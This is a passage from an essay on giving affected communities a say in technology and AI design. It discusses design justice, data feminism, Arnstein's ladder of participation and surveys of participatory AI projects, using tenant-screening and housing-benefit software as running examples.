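That seems right where a victim can recognise the harm, as a pedestrian hit by a car can, and money can make up for it. It works less well for a family that loses its home because of a risk score it has never heard of. People who cannot trace a harm afterwards, or cannot recover from it, have a much better case for a say before the council switches the system on.

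### Repairing past exclusion

The last of the four arguments looks backwards:

1. Institutions that have wrongly excluded people from power should help to repair the exclusion.
2. Companies, universities and governments have wrongly excluded marginalised groups from decisions about technology.
3. Money and better products do not fully repair an exclusion from decisions.
4. Therefore, these institutions should share such decisions with the groups they excluded.

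Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) wrote *Rebuilding Trust* on behalf of Queer in AI, an organisation that supports queer people in the field. They blame a long history of exclusion for systems that are less useful or even harmful to minorities, citing software from Google and Facebook that labelled Black people as gorillas or primates. They want minority communities to take part at every stage, with the power to "change or stop harmful development".

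Exclusion may explain less about these products than Ashwin and colleagues suggest. In the experiment with 400 AI engineers, biased data accounted for most of the bias, and the engineers' identity made no detectable difference. But the argument for repair can still be made without a claim about products. In 1910, Edinburgh's employers stopped training women on typesetting keyboards. Those women lost a good trade, which was unfair to them whether or not it affected the newspapers.

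Establishing who owes what to whom is harder. A company founded in 2024 took no part in excluding people in 1910, though it may well hire through networks which that exclusion shaped. People may also disagree about what form repair should take. In Fung and Gray's account, the political theorist Melissa Lane suggests that countries which used more than their share of the world's carbon budget owe others influence as well as compensation and help with adapting. Some excluded groups might likewise prefer money or training to seats on a committee. If a company repairs the exclusion by promoting a few prosperous queer engineers, a queer person on housing benefit may gain nothing.

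### Who speaks for the group

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò describes a phone call with a freelance journalist he calls Helen. She had given up on a story because she did not know what it was like to be Black, and she offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had been able to immigrate from Nigeria because US law favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into advanced classes and then university. This background set him apart from the people Helen had in mind, and it was also why he was on the phone with her.

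Táíwò accepts the core of standpoint theory but objects to deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. People usually need education, money or connections to get into an influential room, so those present are likely to differ from the people they are supposed to represent. Deferring to them then assists *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. He also doubts that people reliably learn from suffering, writing that "oppression is not a prep school". Trauma can give people insight, but he thinks it damages them more often.

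He proposes building new rooms instead, and his example is Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water source, and within a month residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples, which kept the reported lead level within the legal limit. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them.

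Flint residents worked with independent scientists and gave their neighbours kits for sampling the water. The results discredited the department's report. Years of campaigning won new pipes and a $600 million settlement, but neither could undo the poisoning. The case closely fits Harding's account of knowledge because the residents identified the problem first, although they needed laboratories to prove it.

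An AI company that wants a housing applicant on its advisory panel will probably find someone who has free afternoons, speaks confidently and already knows a person at the company. She may give excellent advice. Táíwò's argument is a reason to ask how she got onto the panel and whether she answers to other applicants, but it is a poor reason to leave applicants off the panel, since the people who would then speak for them are even less like them.

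### When a community rejects feminist aims

The Edinburgh compositors who campaigned against women at the keyboards were an affected community too. Technofeminists can answer that the women were also affected and should have had an equal say. This answer is good but incomplete. Ashwin and colleagues mention a more recent failure, in which early information technology projects in rural India used participatory design but still deepened inequalities of caste and gender.

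The case is harder when everyone has a say and the majority still rejects feminist aims. For example, a village savings cooperative might commission a lending app, and its members, including many of the women, might vote that wives need their husbands' approval to borrow, while husbands may borrow freely. A designer committed to community control should build the app as instructed, but a feminist designer would want to refuse.

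Stilz's account of self-rule supports the cooperative, because a group governs itself according to shared values and outside influence over its decisions can undermine that. An outsider who overrules the members for their own good also treats them as less than equals. But the rule gives some members power over others. A husband has a real interest in his wife's debts if their household must repay them, but she has the same interest in his, so this cannot justify a rule that binds only wives. Other members' opinions about how a marriage should work are what Lagerspetz calls "nosy" preferences, and holding them does not make a member an affected party.

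Asking the women becomes a formality if feminists assume that any woman who disagrees with them has by definition not reflected enough, because then no vote could count against the feminist view. The women who voted for the rule may still not have reflected enough to achieve a standpoint, since people do absorb demeaning ideas about themselves.

A better reply is that a vote cannot settle everything. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that even in an ideal world, the logic of democracy would limit what democracies may decide. A vote draws its authority from the equal standing of the voters, and a rule that makes half of them dependent on the other half erodes that standing. So a designer could reasonably insist that each member control her own borrowing, and leave the interest rates, the language and the repayment terms to the cooperative. She should admit that the members did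 not choose this limit, though they remain free to hire someone else.

### The case for experts, markets and elections

Many people would say that existing institutions already protect affected people better than new committees would. Experts can measure risks that lay people misjudge, which is why patients do not vote on drug doses. Markets give companies a reason to find out what people want, and customers can leave a bad product without attending meetings. Elected governments represent everyone, including taxpayers and people who might need help next year. A special say for affected groups gives some citizens extra influence, most of which probably goes to those with the time to organise. It can also add to the number of authorities people live under. Dahl noted that the people of Fridley, Minnesota, lived under eleven layers of government.

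The argument for giving affected people a say in design is strong where its assumptions hold. Someone choosing between two meal-planning apps does not need a say in how they are designed, and a safety test for a medical device should depend on evidence rather than a vote. Participation also takes up free time, which applicants for housing benefit may need for other things.

These assumptions mostly don't hold for the housing software, though. Flint's department had plenty of expertise, but its scientists worked for the government whose decision they were defending. The residents needed experts who answered to them, so expertise and participation were compatible.

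Markets respond to customers, and here the customer is the council. Even when affected people can bargain directly, those with the most at stake usually have the least power. Fung and Gray summarise the philosopher Thomas Christiano's example of a low-paid worker who needs a restaurant job to pay the rent, while the owner can hire somebody else. An applicant facing eviction is in an even weaker position, because no other council is competing for her application.

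A housing benefit claimant can vote in council elections, but her one vote covers everything the council does, and most other voters will never apply for housing benefit. She may also have no vote in the country where a company trained the underlying model. Elections still matter because an elected council has the authority to spend public money, which a participatory panel does not obviously have, and the council can share that authority with claimants.

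## Design justice and data feminism in practice

Design justice and data feminism are the two main attempts to offer designers practical guidance on giving affected people a say. Both consist largely of short principles, which are easier to judge when applied to a real product, such as the software many American landlords use to screen tenants.

Tenant-screening software rates how likely an applicant is to pay the rent. Klein and D'Ignazio consider the eviction, arrest and credit records behind these ratings unreliable, partly because there is no standard way of collecting or publishing them. They add that relying on these records disproportionately affects people of colour. If a landlord took a woman to court for withholding rent over a broken boiler, then repaired it and dropped the case, the court filing may still lower her score years later. A vendor that learned of such cases would probably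 ask its engineers for a more accurate score, whereas a designer who followed design justice or data feminism would first ask whether anyone but the landlord needs a score.

### The Design Justice Network

On 21 June 2015, thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers met at the Allied Media Conference in Detroit for a workshop planned by Una Lee, Jenny Lee and Melissa Moore. According to the Design Justice Network's *Principles for Design Justice*, a self-published magazine about the workshop, the participants wanted to distinguish design justice from design with good intentions, which can still do harm.

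Participants practised on three projects from Detroit, including a winter coat for homeless people that converts into a sleeping bag. For each project they drew three overlapping circles, for the people who took part in the design, those who benefited and those who were harmed. Homeless people belonged in both of the last two circles, because the coat kept them warm but, the participants thought, also perpetuated poverty by appearing to solve it. They offered no evidence that the coat had delayed anyone's housing, and a person sleeping outside in a Detroit winter might have considered the harm much smaller. The exercise was still useful because it raised a question about harm that would not come up if a designer counted only the beneficiaries.

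These three questions, about who takes part, who benefits and who is harmed, are now closely associated with Costanza-Chock, who points out in *Design Justice* that the term came from this wider group of practitioners. The network's coordinators refined the workshop's draft, revised it at the 2017 conference and released it in 2018. In substance, the Design Justice Network asks its supporters to:

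1. use design to sustain and heal communities and to free people from oppression;
2. give the central place to people whom the outcome directly affects;
3. judge a design by its effect on the community, whatever the designer intended;
4. treat change as something that grows out of an accountable and accessible process;
5. act as facilitators rather than experts;
6. regard everyone as an expert on their own experience;
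7. share design knowledge and tools with communities;
8. work towards lasting results that communities lead and control;
9. avoid exploitation, and reconnect people with the earth and each other;
10. look for what already works locally before designing anything new.

The vendor, the landlords and the companies that sell records take part in designing tenant screening, but nobody like the woman with the broken boiler does. Landlords benefit when they avoid unpaid rent, and applicants with clean records benefit because they may get an answer sooner. The woman is harmed, although she may have benefited from quick approval for an earlier flat.

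### The designer as facilitator

In *Design Practices*, Costanza-Chock describes three demands that go beyond hiring a more diverse team. People with direct experience of the problem should take part throughout, those most affected should lead, and communities should own both the process and its results. A designer who accepts these demands would go to a tenants' union, find out what its members are working on and offer to help, rather than recruit tenants for a project she already controls. If the members already keep a shared spreadsheet of bad landlords, she might follow the tenth principle by improving it before proposing an AI system.

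For *#MoreThanCode*, a study of people who use technology for social justice in the United States, Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed 109 practitioners and held focus groups with 79 participants. The study includes examples of what can go wrong in technology projects. One practitioner had seen an iPad self-assessment tool for elderly people fail completely, while a printed brochure on the same subject did much better. A funder had paid for a tool that helped low-paid workers claim a tax credit. Many people used it in English, but almost nobody used the Spanish and Vietnamese versions, and the funder did not know why.

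These stories come from people who mostly favoured community-led work already, so they cannot establish how often such work succeeds. They are still a good reason to ask people what they need before paying for software.

Another story from the same study gives a reason for caution about the fifth principle. A programme manager had helped build a system for registering voters by text message, and the team then added voting. Text messages are not encrypted, so anyone who obtained the phone companies' records could have seen how people voted. A community might well have asked for that feature, and its members' knowledge of their own lives would not have warned them about the phone records. They needed an expert to explain the danger and then leave the decision to them. The principle is right that the community should have the final say, but "facilitator rather than expert" is a poor description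 of that role.

### From scoring tenants to investigating landlords

Data feminism starts from data but leads to a similar change of direction. D'Ignazio and Klein published seven principles in 2020. In 2024, they restated these principles for AI and tentatively proposed two more.

The first principle, *examine power*, means finding out which groups built a system and gain from it, and which groups it puts at a disadvantage. In 2024 Klein and D'Ignazio gave more weight to economic power than they had in the book, because they thought companies had since taken almost complete control of AI research. They also mention the artist Mimi Ọnụọha's *Library of Missing Datasets*, which draws attention to data that nobody has collected. Tenants' lack of information about landlords is one such gap, since vendors have no customers who would pay to fill it.

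Klein and D'Ignazio would like designers to build systems "in the service of tenant power". Designers would then focus on what a tenant needs to know before she signs a lease, rather than on how accurately a program predicts whether she will pay. She needs to know how long the landlord takes to fix the heating, how often he takes tenants to court, how those cases end and whether he returns deposits. A tool that told her this would need different data, such as inspection reports and tenants' repair requests. Its makers would also have to test it differently, by checking whether tenants avoided bad landlords or got their repairs done.

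A landlord could reasonably respond that when a tenant stops paying, the owner still owes the mortgage and may wait months for a court date. Landlords also have to choose between applicants somehow, and a landlord without any records may judge applicants by their accents or demand a deposit that poorer tenants can't afford. The vendor could add that it only supplies information and leaves the decision to the landlord, and that US law lets applicants dispute errors in their reports.

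These answers justify some screening, but they don't justify using arrests that never led to a conviction or withholding information about landlords from tenants. The vendor's claim that the landlord decides is weak if the landlord sees only a score. The right to dispute an error is valuable, but someone else may have rented the flat by the time the vendor corrects the report.

Landlords could also fairly object to a simple count of evictions in the tenants' tool. An owner who accepts people with poor credit will probably end up in court more often than one who turns them away, so the count would steer tenants away from some of the landlords most willing to take them. Where flats are scarce, an applicant may also have to accept a landlord she knows is bad. The information might be more useful to a tenants' union bargaining with the owner of twenty buildings.

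### The other data feminism principles

Klein and D'Ignazio discuss tenant screening only under their first principle, but it can illustrate the others too.

To *challenge power*, a team can collect *counterdata*, which document something that institutions have ignored. Ride-hailing drivers do this through the Worker Info Exchange, which pools their data so they can question the companies they work for. A tenants' union could pool its members' repair requests and eviction notices in the same way. Klein and D'Ignazio warn of a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also the most endangered by it. A landlord who got hold of the union's database, for example, could refuse to rent to anyone on it. The team might therefore publish totals for each building and keep the names offline, or decide with the tenants not to build a database.

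The principle *Rethink binaries and hierarchies* starts with the division of people into men and women, but Klein and D'Ignazio extend it to software that supposedly measures complicated qualities such as employability. Being a good tenant is another such quality, so a team screening tenants could record why an applicant missed a payment instead of reducing her history to one number. It would also check that a trans applicant who has changed her name does not lose her rental history or get a stranger's.

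Teams that follow the principle *elevate emotion and embodiment* treat what people learn from living with a problem as knowledge. An inspector might list a broken lift as a minor fault, while a wheelchair user on the fifth floor would describe being locked in. Klein and D'Ignazio describe how institutions can discount such knowledge. They write that research teams led by Black women first documented misogynistic, racist and pornographic material in large collections of images and text such as LAION, which developers use to train AI. According to them, LAION's makers took notice only after white researchers at Stanford repeated the work.

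To *embrace pluralism*, a team combines several perspectives and gives priority to people with local or direct experience. Klein and D'Ignazio cite a project in which Maria Antoniak and colleagues asked pregnant people and healthcare providers about their hopes and fears for a chatbot before anyone built one, and produced a set of values to guide later work. D'Ignazio has also helped activists design a tool that finds news reports of feminicide. A housing team would similarly consult rejected applicants, current tenants and housing lawyers before it settled on a product. Some current tenants may like screening because they want neighbours who pay their share of the bills, so consulting more people may also reveal more disagreement.

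*Consider context* is the principle a vendor could adopt most easily. Klein and D'Ignazio recommend documenting datasets as carefully as archivists do, and publishing "model cards" that explain what a model is for and how well it works. A screening company would record whether each eviction case ended in a judgment, a settlement or a withdrawal, and how complete each court's records are. This would help the woman with the broken boiler even if the company kept scoring tenants.

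The last of the original seven principles, *make labour visible*, concerns data workers and anyone else whose work a system depends on. Under it, the tenants' union would budget for the members who spend their evenings typing in repair requests, and name those who want to be named. Researchers have since tried out data feminism's principles in workshops on data annotation.

The two principles Klein and D'Ignazio proposed in 2024 are about environmental impact and consent. They argue that people in poorer countries suffer more from climate change while contributing far less to it, and that its effects also differ by gender. A team would therefore ask whether the job needs a large model, and who lives near the data centre that runs it. Scoring a tenant takes very little computing, so the environmental principle would matter more if the vendor added a chatbot. Ana Valdivia (2025) develops this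 concern as *data ecofeminism*, which combines data feminism with ecofeminist thought about the links between environmental harm and women's oppression.

Klein and D'Ignazio mention a model from Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organisation, in which consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. An applicant who has to authorise a background check before a landlord will consider her has not consented freely, and she cannot reverse her consent once the landlord has read the report. Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge feminist criticism that consent focuses too much on the individual, and are interested in collective forms. For example, a tenants' union could vote on how to use its pooled data and still allow any member to withdraw her own records.

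### Later frameworks

Later writers have mostly tried to widen the range of people such principles serve. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature, including data feminism and design justice, for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. They criticise early research on data justice for coming mainly from Europe and North America and neglecting ideas such as Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person exists through relationships with others. Such ideas could make a practical difference. For instance, where an extended family shares the rent, a score for one member predicts very little. Leslie and colleagues also wrote separate questions for researchers, policymakers, developers and affected communities, recognising that these groups can't all act on the same advice.

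Most ethical guidance in human-computer interaction is written for researchers. In *Frameworking for a Community-led Feminist Ethics*, Henriques, Nicolau and Montague (2023) criticise this because it implies that researchers do not belong to the communities they study. They also think that fixed codes leave too little room for local circumstances. They propose a continuing process they call "frameworking" and a toolkit that communities could use without researchers. For example, a tenants' union might use the toolkit to set its own rules about naming landlords and revise them after a bad experience. The toolkit was still in progress in 2023, so there were no results to judge it by.

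A coalition of feminist groups has turned to governments instead. The Gender in Digital Coalition published the Association for Progressive Communications' *Feminist guiding principles and commitments for global AI governance* on 6 July 2026, for the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, was involved. The coalition wants indicators and accountability mechanisms to make governments' commitments to gender equality measurable. It has good reason to ask for them, since many existing frameworks on gender and AI show no sign of implementation. A government that has agreed to an indicator has to report a figure, whereas a company can quietly drop a voluntary principle when money is short. In housing, that figure might be the share of rejected applicants who were told why.

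### Vague and conflicting principles

Some of the best evidence that the design justice principles are vague comes from people who support them. The Design Justice Network's *From the Desks of Principles at Work* (2022) describes reading them with a feeling of possible change mixed with "Ok, how?" At the launch of Costanza-Chock's book in April 2020, an audience member asked how to apply the principles at a car insurance company. Danny Spitzberg and Yindi Pei recall that there was no satisfying answer, so eight people developed a workshop on the problem. Over two years they held nine workshops, with more than 800 participants.

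These workshops produced sensible but modest advice, including checklists for personal reflection, finding like-minded colleagues and mapping how a company makes its major design decisions. Spitzberg and Pei also warn that an employee who promotes the principles may become an "ethics owner", who has the duty to improve things but no power to do so. A designer at a screening company who read all ten principles to her manager might end up in that position.

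Vague language can also be used against its original purpose. In the same publication, the design researcher M Strickland describes managers who wanted interviewers to press distressed participants for details of their traumas. When Strickland held back, the managers said it was important to "lean into discomfort", which Strickland understood as advice to people with power on how to face criticism. The South African designer Jhono Bennett has a similar concern about the word "community", which planners often use for an imaginary group of poor people who all agree. Bennett suggests naming the actual group, such as the churchgoers or the football players.

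A team learns little from a principle if nobody can tell when the team has broken it. Supporters can fairly reply that principles have to be general to cover winter coats, city plans and software, but some of these principles can still be checked. Tenants can check whether their union has the power to shut down a tool, and anyone can check whether a company has documented its court records. It is much harder to tell when a database has failed to heal a community.

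The principles can also conflict. A union that publishes landlords' court records without asking them challenges power but ignores their consent. Klein and D'Ignazio's concern with power suggests a reason to accept this when the landlord is a large company, which can defend itself and chose to go into business, but the reason is much weaker when the landlord is a widow renting out her spare room. Design justice faces a similar conflict if the union's members vote to add a list of disruptive neighbours. Under community control, the designer should build the list, but a designer who also wants to free people from oppression might see it as another screening system. Neither set of principles includes a rule for settling such cases, so the team has to debate them and should be open about which principle it gave up.

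### Who uses the frameworks

Support for design justice has grown quickly. More than 300 people and organisations had adopted the principles when Costanza-Chock's book came out in 2020, and Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network* gives a later count of over 2,700. But anyone can sign, and signing does not commit a designer to changing any project. In *#MoreThanCode*, nearly all the interviewees thought affected people should be involved throughout a project, but the study still recommended that the field move beyond stating this as a goal.

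Research papers are a slightly better guide. *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) reports that the number of papers using the term "social justice" increased during the 2020s at CHI and DIS, two major conferences in the field. It distinguishes research that tries to design something from research that uses justice to analyse existing systems. Both can be valuable, but only the first kind can follow design principles. Researchers have also cited Bardzell's six qualities more often than they have seriously used them.

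Citation counts can also understate the influence of these ideas, or at least how common the practice is. *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022) treats design justice as a natural counterpart to methods that computing researchers took from education and the social sciences. A team using those methods might do much of what the Design Justice Network recommends without having heard of the network.

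Klein and D'Ignazio write that universities and public bodies have taken up data feminism. They also find "far too few examples" of AI work aimed at justice, and describe feminist work as a small minority of the research at FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Because they created the framework and have an interest in its success, their remarks about how rare such work is are more convincing than their claim that institutions have adopted data feminism. These observations don't show how many projects have followed a whole set of principles, or whether the products of those projects turned out better than others.

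The Design Justice Network is also small. Membership fees of about $75,000 a year supported it in 2021 and 2022, according to its *2024 End of Year Update To all Members & Signatories* (2024). Two grants then brought in $375,000 a year for two years. At the end of 2024 its unpaid steering committee announced that it wanted to move away from academia and industry and return to local organising. This shift fits the network's origins in Detroit, but it is awkward for supporters at insurance or screening companies, who already had trouble applying the principles at work.

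The committee has since tried to share its power. In June 2025 the Design Justice Network (2025) invited nine local groups to nominate delegates and acknowledged open conflict among its members. In its first update of 2026, the Design Justice Network (2026) reported talks with five local groups, a continuing rupture with former committee members and contractors, and about $103,000 in the bank. That is enough for workshops and small grants, but hardly enough to check what 2,700 signatories do with its principles.

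## How much say participants get, and at which stage

A designer who has signed the design justice principles could use the word "participation" both for putting a tenants' union in charge of a project and for emailing its members a survey. To judge what the word means in a given project, readers need to know how much power the participants had and over which decisions. For example, housing benefit claimants could have a veto over the wording of refusal letters but no influence on the software that decides who is refused.

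### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participants' power comes from American city planning. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight ways in which officials involve residents in public programmes. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and took many of her examples from it. A council with housing benefit software could stand on any of her eight rungs, which run here from least power to most:

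| Rung | What the council might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put claimants on an advisory committee so that officials can win their support and use their names |
| 2. Therapy | Send rejected claimants on a budgeting course, as though their own failings had caused the refusals |
| 3. Informing | Publish a leaflet on how the software scores applications |
| 4. Consultation | Survey claimants about the scoring, with no obligation to act on their answers |
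| 5. Placation | Give two hand-picked claimants seats on a board of eleven |
| 6. Partnership | Share control of the scoring rules with a claimants' organisation, on terms that neither side can change alone |
| 7. Delegated power | Give claimants a majority on the board that approves or withdraws the software |
| 8. Citizen control | Fund a claimants' organisation to run the scheme and decide whether to use software at all |

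Arnstein classed the two lowest rungs of her ladder as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power. The board counts as tokenism, even with claimants on it, because the other nine members could outvote them every time.

Informing people can also be a way to silence them. In Providence, Rhode Island, a city agency proposed six small playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white, four of them in the white district. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation about land and costs. Most residents plainly did not understand it, but they endorsed the plan. A software vendor could silence claimants in the same way by giving them a long explanation of statistics.

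Philadelphia's residents reached the partnership rung by threatening to protest. The city had written an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money and then called a hasty meeting to get it endorsed. The residents demanded time to read it and rewrote the section on their own role. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and over $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. The city could not send a plan to its council until it had settled any disagreements with the residents. Because the residents held a minority of the seats, the money and the power to hold up a plan probably mattered more than their votes.

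Arnstein estimated that only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents. In all but one of those, residents had forced the city to negotiate.

Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. It treats residents and officials as two uniform groups, although members of each disagree among themselves. It also ranks how much power participants have, which doesn't determine how good the results are. A claimants' organisation in full control could still choose bad software. Arnstein listed several objections to community control, including higher costs, opportunists within the community, and the risk that residents gain control of a programme without enough money to make it work. She took these objections seriously, but reported the answer from advocates of community control that everything else had failed.

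### From consulting to owning

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, drew up a scheme for AI projects from nine traditions, including participatory design, voting theory and action research. It has four levels, which can again be applied to the housing software:

- *Consult*: claimants say which errors worry them most, and the team decides what to do about it.
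- *Include*: claimants discuss options that officials have already drawn up, such as which records the software may use.
- *Collaborate*: claimants and engineers draft the options together, perhaps a scoring rule that allows for irregular shifts, and the council picks one.
- *Own*: claimants decide how the project will run, what it is for and whether it needs AI.

Delgado and colleagues apply these levels to four matters: why the team wants participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form. A project can therefore rank high on one and low on another. For example, claimants might collaborate closely on an application form while nobody consults them about the score. The scheme is descriptive, and Delgado and colleagues do not think every project should aim for ownership.

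They used it to examine 80 research papers that reported designing AI with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. Most of the projects only consulted people. All 80 sought participants' input on the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight let them influence the model, such as what it should optimise or the confidence level required to flag someone, and only eight involved them in deciding the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

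None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly due to how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers, because a project whose participants rejected AI would be unlikely to lead to a paper about designing it.

Many teams used substitutes for the affected people. Teachers stood in for children, and actors stood in for patients. In some projects, human-computer interaction specialists spoke to participants for the engineers, and one interviewee on the technical side "hardly got to talk to them at all". Other teams trained a model on participants' choices and had it vote on their behalf.

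One interviewee had used a model to vote on participants' behalf about how to allocate resources, since each decision took about a minute and nobody could vote a hundred times a day. This was a sensible solution, but participants changed their minds while training the model. Someone might start out wanting resources allocated nearby, then begin to care about poverty elsewhere after comparing many pairs of options. A model trained only on the early answers would have kept voting for something the person no longer wanted.

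### Which stages participants reach

Delgado and colleagues mainly measured how much say participants had. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers the stages at which participants had a say. Its atlas of 131 projects, compiled from public documents, is the largest such collection. The table shows how many of these projects involved people at each stage, with an example of what claimants might influence at that stage of the housing software. Many projects involved people at several stages, so the figures add up to more than 131.

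| Stage | Projects | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% | Whether to look for fraud or for eligible people who never apply |
| Governance | 72 | 55% | Who can order changes or withdraw the software |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% | Which errors count as serious |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% | Which old case files to use |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% | Which applications the software scores |
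| Design | 24 | 18% | What an applicant sees on the screen |
| Model training | 16 | 12% | What the model learns to predict |
| Model development | 9 | 7% | What kind of model to build |

The low figures for training and development are unsurprising. Claimants can discuss the software's purpose without technical knowledge, but training takes computing power and access to the model, and an outside supplier may not give even the council that access.

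The technical stages are no less important. Suppose claimants persuade the council to look for eligible people who never apply. If the engineers then train the model on old applications, it will learn nothing about people who never sent one. The choice of data would undo what the claimants had achieved, perhaps without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the claimants would have to be involved again when the engineers choose the data and when someone tests the result.

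Some groups do take part in building models. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes Masakhane, an online community working on machine translation for African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined. They voted on meeting agendas and moved between collecting text, judging translations and building models. One project produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. But many of Masakhane's members are language-technology researchers, so its success does not show that claimants without such training could do the same.

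### Why two surveys disagree

Mushkani classified 39 of the projects as led by communities, 26 as co-design (in which participants and developers design something together), 22 as participatory governance, and only six as public consultations. Communities appear to run AI projects often in these figures but hardly ever in Delgado's.

Most of the difference probably comes from how each study selected projects. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions, and excluded those that merely tested a product on users. Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that reported using participatory techniques to design AI, and then asked how much influence participants had. Many of their 80 projects might not have met Mushkani's criteria.

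The sources also differed. Mushkani started from an earlier collection of 95 projects and focused on public, civic and humanitarian work. Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences. Researchers who publish there often have a semester or a short grant to finish their work.

Neither survey can show how common participation is in AI as a whole, because that would require a sample of all AI projects, including the many whose developers never considered consulting anyone. Mushkani warns against treating the atlas as a census. About half its records (65 of 131) are from North America and Europe, but the searches were mainly in English and German, and cities there are more likely to publish registers of the algorithms they use. The atlas would miss a project in rural Bolivia that had no website, however much power it gave its participants.

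Some entries may also involve less influence than their labels suggest. Mushkani kept some borderline cases, such as systems in a city register with documented oversight, and marked 24 records for possible further review. If residents can only read the register and send comments, their participation would fall on the informing or consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder.

### How participation fails

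*Participation-washing* means presenting a project as participatory when participants cannot change its decisions. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers about it in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images, or pick out traffic lights to prove they are human, participate as workers, often without knowing it. Consultation is a short episode, such as a workshop. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubted that companies could manage such a partnership, because a commercial product has to earn money from the people it is supposed to serve.

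Consultation often fails because somebody has fixed the agenda before it starts. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using software that scores families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county said community engagement had been a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, examined the county's documents and found that the "external stakeholders" were mostly professionals, including caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a judge. The families appeared in the documents only as people whose data the software would use.

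According to the county's records, the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. Pandey and Saxena found no sign that anyone could challenge the tool's premise that signs of poverty may indicate danger to a child. A parent may have objected to this premise at a meeting, but no such objection appears in the records.

Funders can set the agenda too. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, government agencies and international bodies about 14 "AI for social good" projects. One organisation sent several ideas to a technology company offering grants, and the company chose one that was not the organisation's priority. The grant paid for three months of work by a student team. The students' model led to a publication, but the organisation never got to use the model.

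People may answer even an open question narrowly if they think their options are limited. In repeated surveys, mothers in poor American neighbourhoods said they most wanted playgrounds. Arnstein thought they asked for something small because they believed they might get it, and that they might have answered differently if they had known free health insurance was possible. Claimants who think the software is inevitable may likewise ask only for a clearer refusal letter.

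In other cases people raise the right objection but have no way to make it affect the decision. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Opponents spent years organising, and in 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology that mostly white cities were banning. The council renewed the contract, and one member said victims of crime wanted every available tool.

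Pandey and Saxena argue that the council turned an objection about racism into one preference among others, which other preferences could then outweigh. That is a little unfair to the council, since crime victims are also affected and elected members have to choose. But nothing obliged the council to answer Petty's point about bias, and by then the police had been using the technology for three years.

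Pandey and Saxena call the wider pattern a *legibility trap*. Agencies record participation in countable forms, such as attendance and categories of comment, which have room for a request for better data security but not for a demand to abandon the system. Pandey and Saxena picked only three places to illustrate different parts of their argument, so they cannot say how often this happens. Oakland partly escaped the trap because its council must consider a privacy commission's advice before approving surveillance technology, though the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

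Companies can also reject participants' input outright. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts for *Going public*. One practitioner recalled being told to go back to the participants and "get a different answer".

Participants also do a lot of work for little or no pay. In Lin and colleagues' study, one organisation measured grass at about a thousand points to train a model of grassland quality. Another had to win the trust of mothers who feared that a request for their phone numbers was a scam. The academic teams often got publications from these projects, but only two of the 14 reached real use. A woman quoted by Arnstein made a similar complaint about surveys in the 1960s, saying that the interviewer earned $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day".

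The two successful projects were a chatbot for farmers and a tool that used a simple statistical model to detect misinformation during elections. In both, the community organisation had started the project, helped to lead it and obtained training for its staff. Lin and colleagues' interviewees believed these conditions lead to success. However, five other interviewees had started projects for their organisations but had not seen them deployed, so starting a project is not enough on its own. The sample probably favoured well-publicised projects, and some of the projects were still under way.

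Participants' work can also mainly benefit other people. Birhane and colleagues distinguish participation that improves an algorithm from participation that explores what to build. People who help document a dataset may make a system more accurate without having any say over its use, and a more accurate camera system can still be used against refugees. Birhane and colleagues also worry that companies will use the language data that Masakhane's volunteers share openly and give the volunteers' communities little in return.

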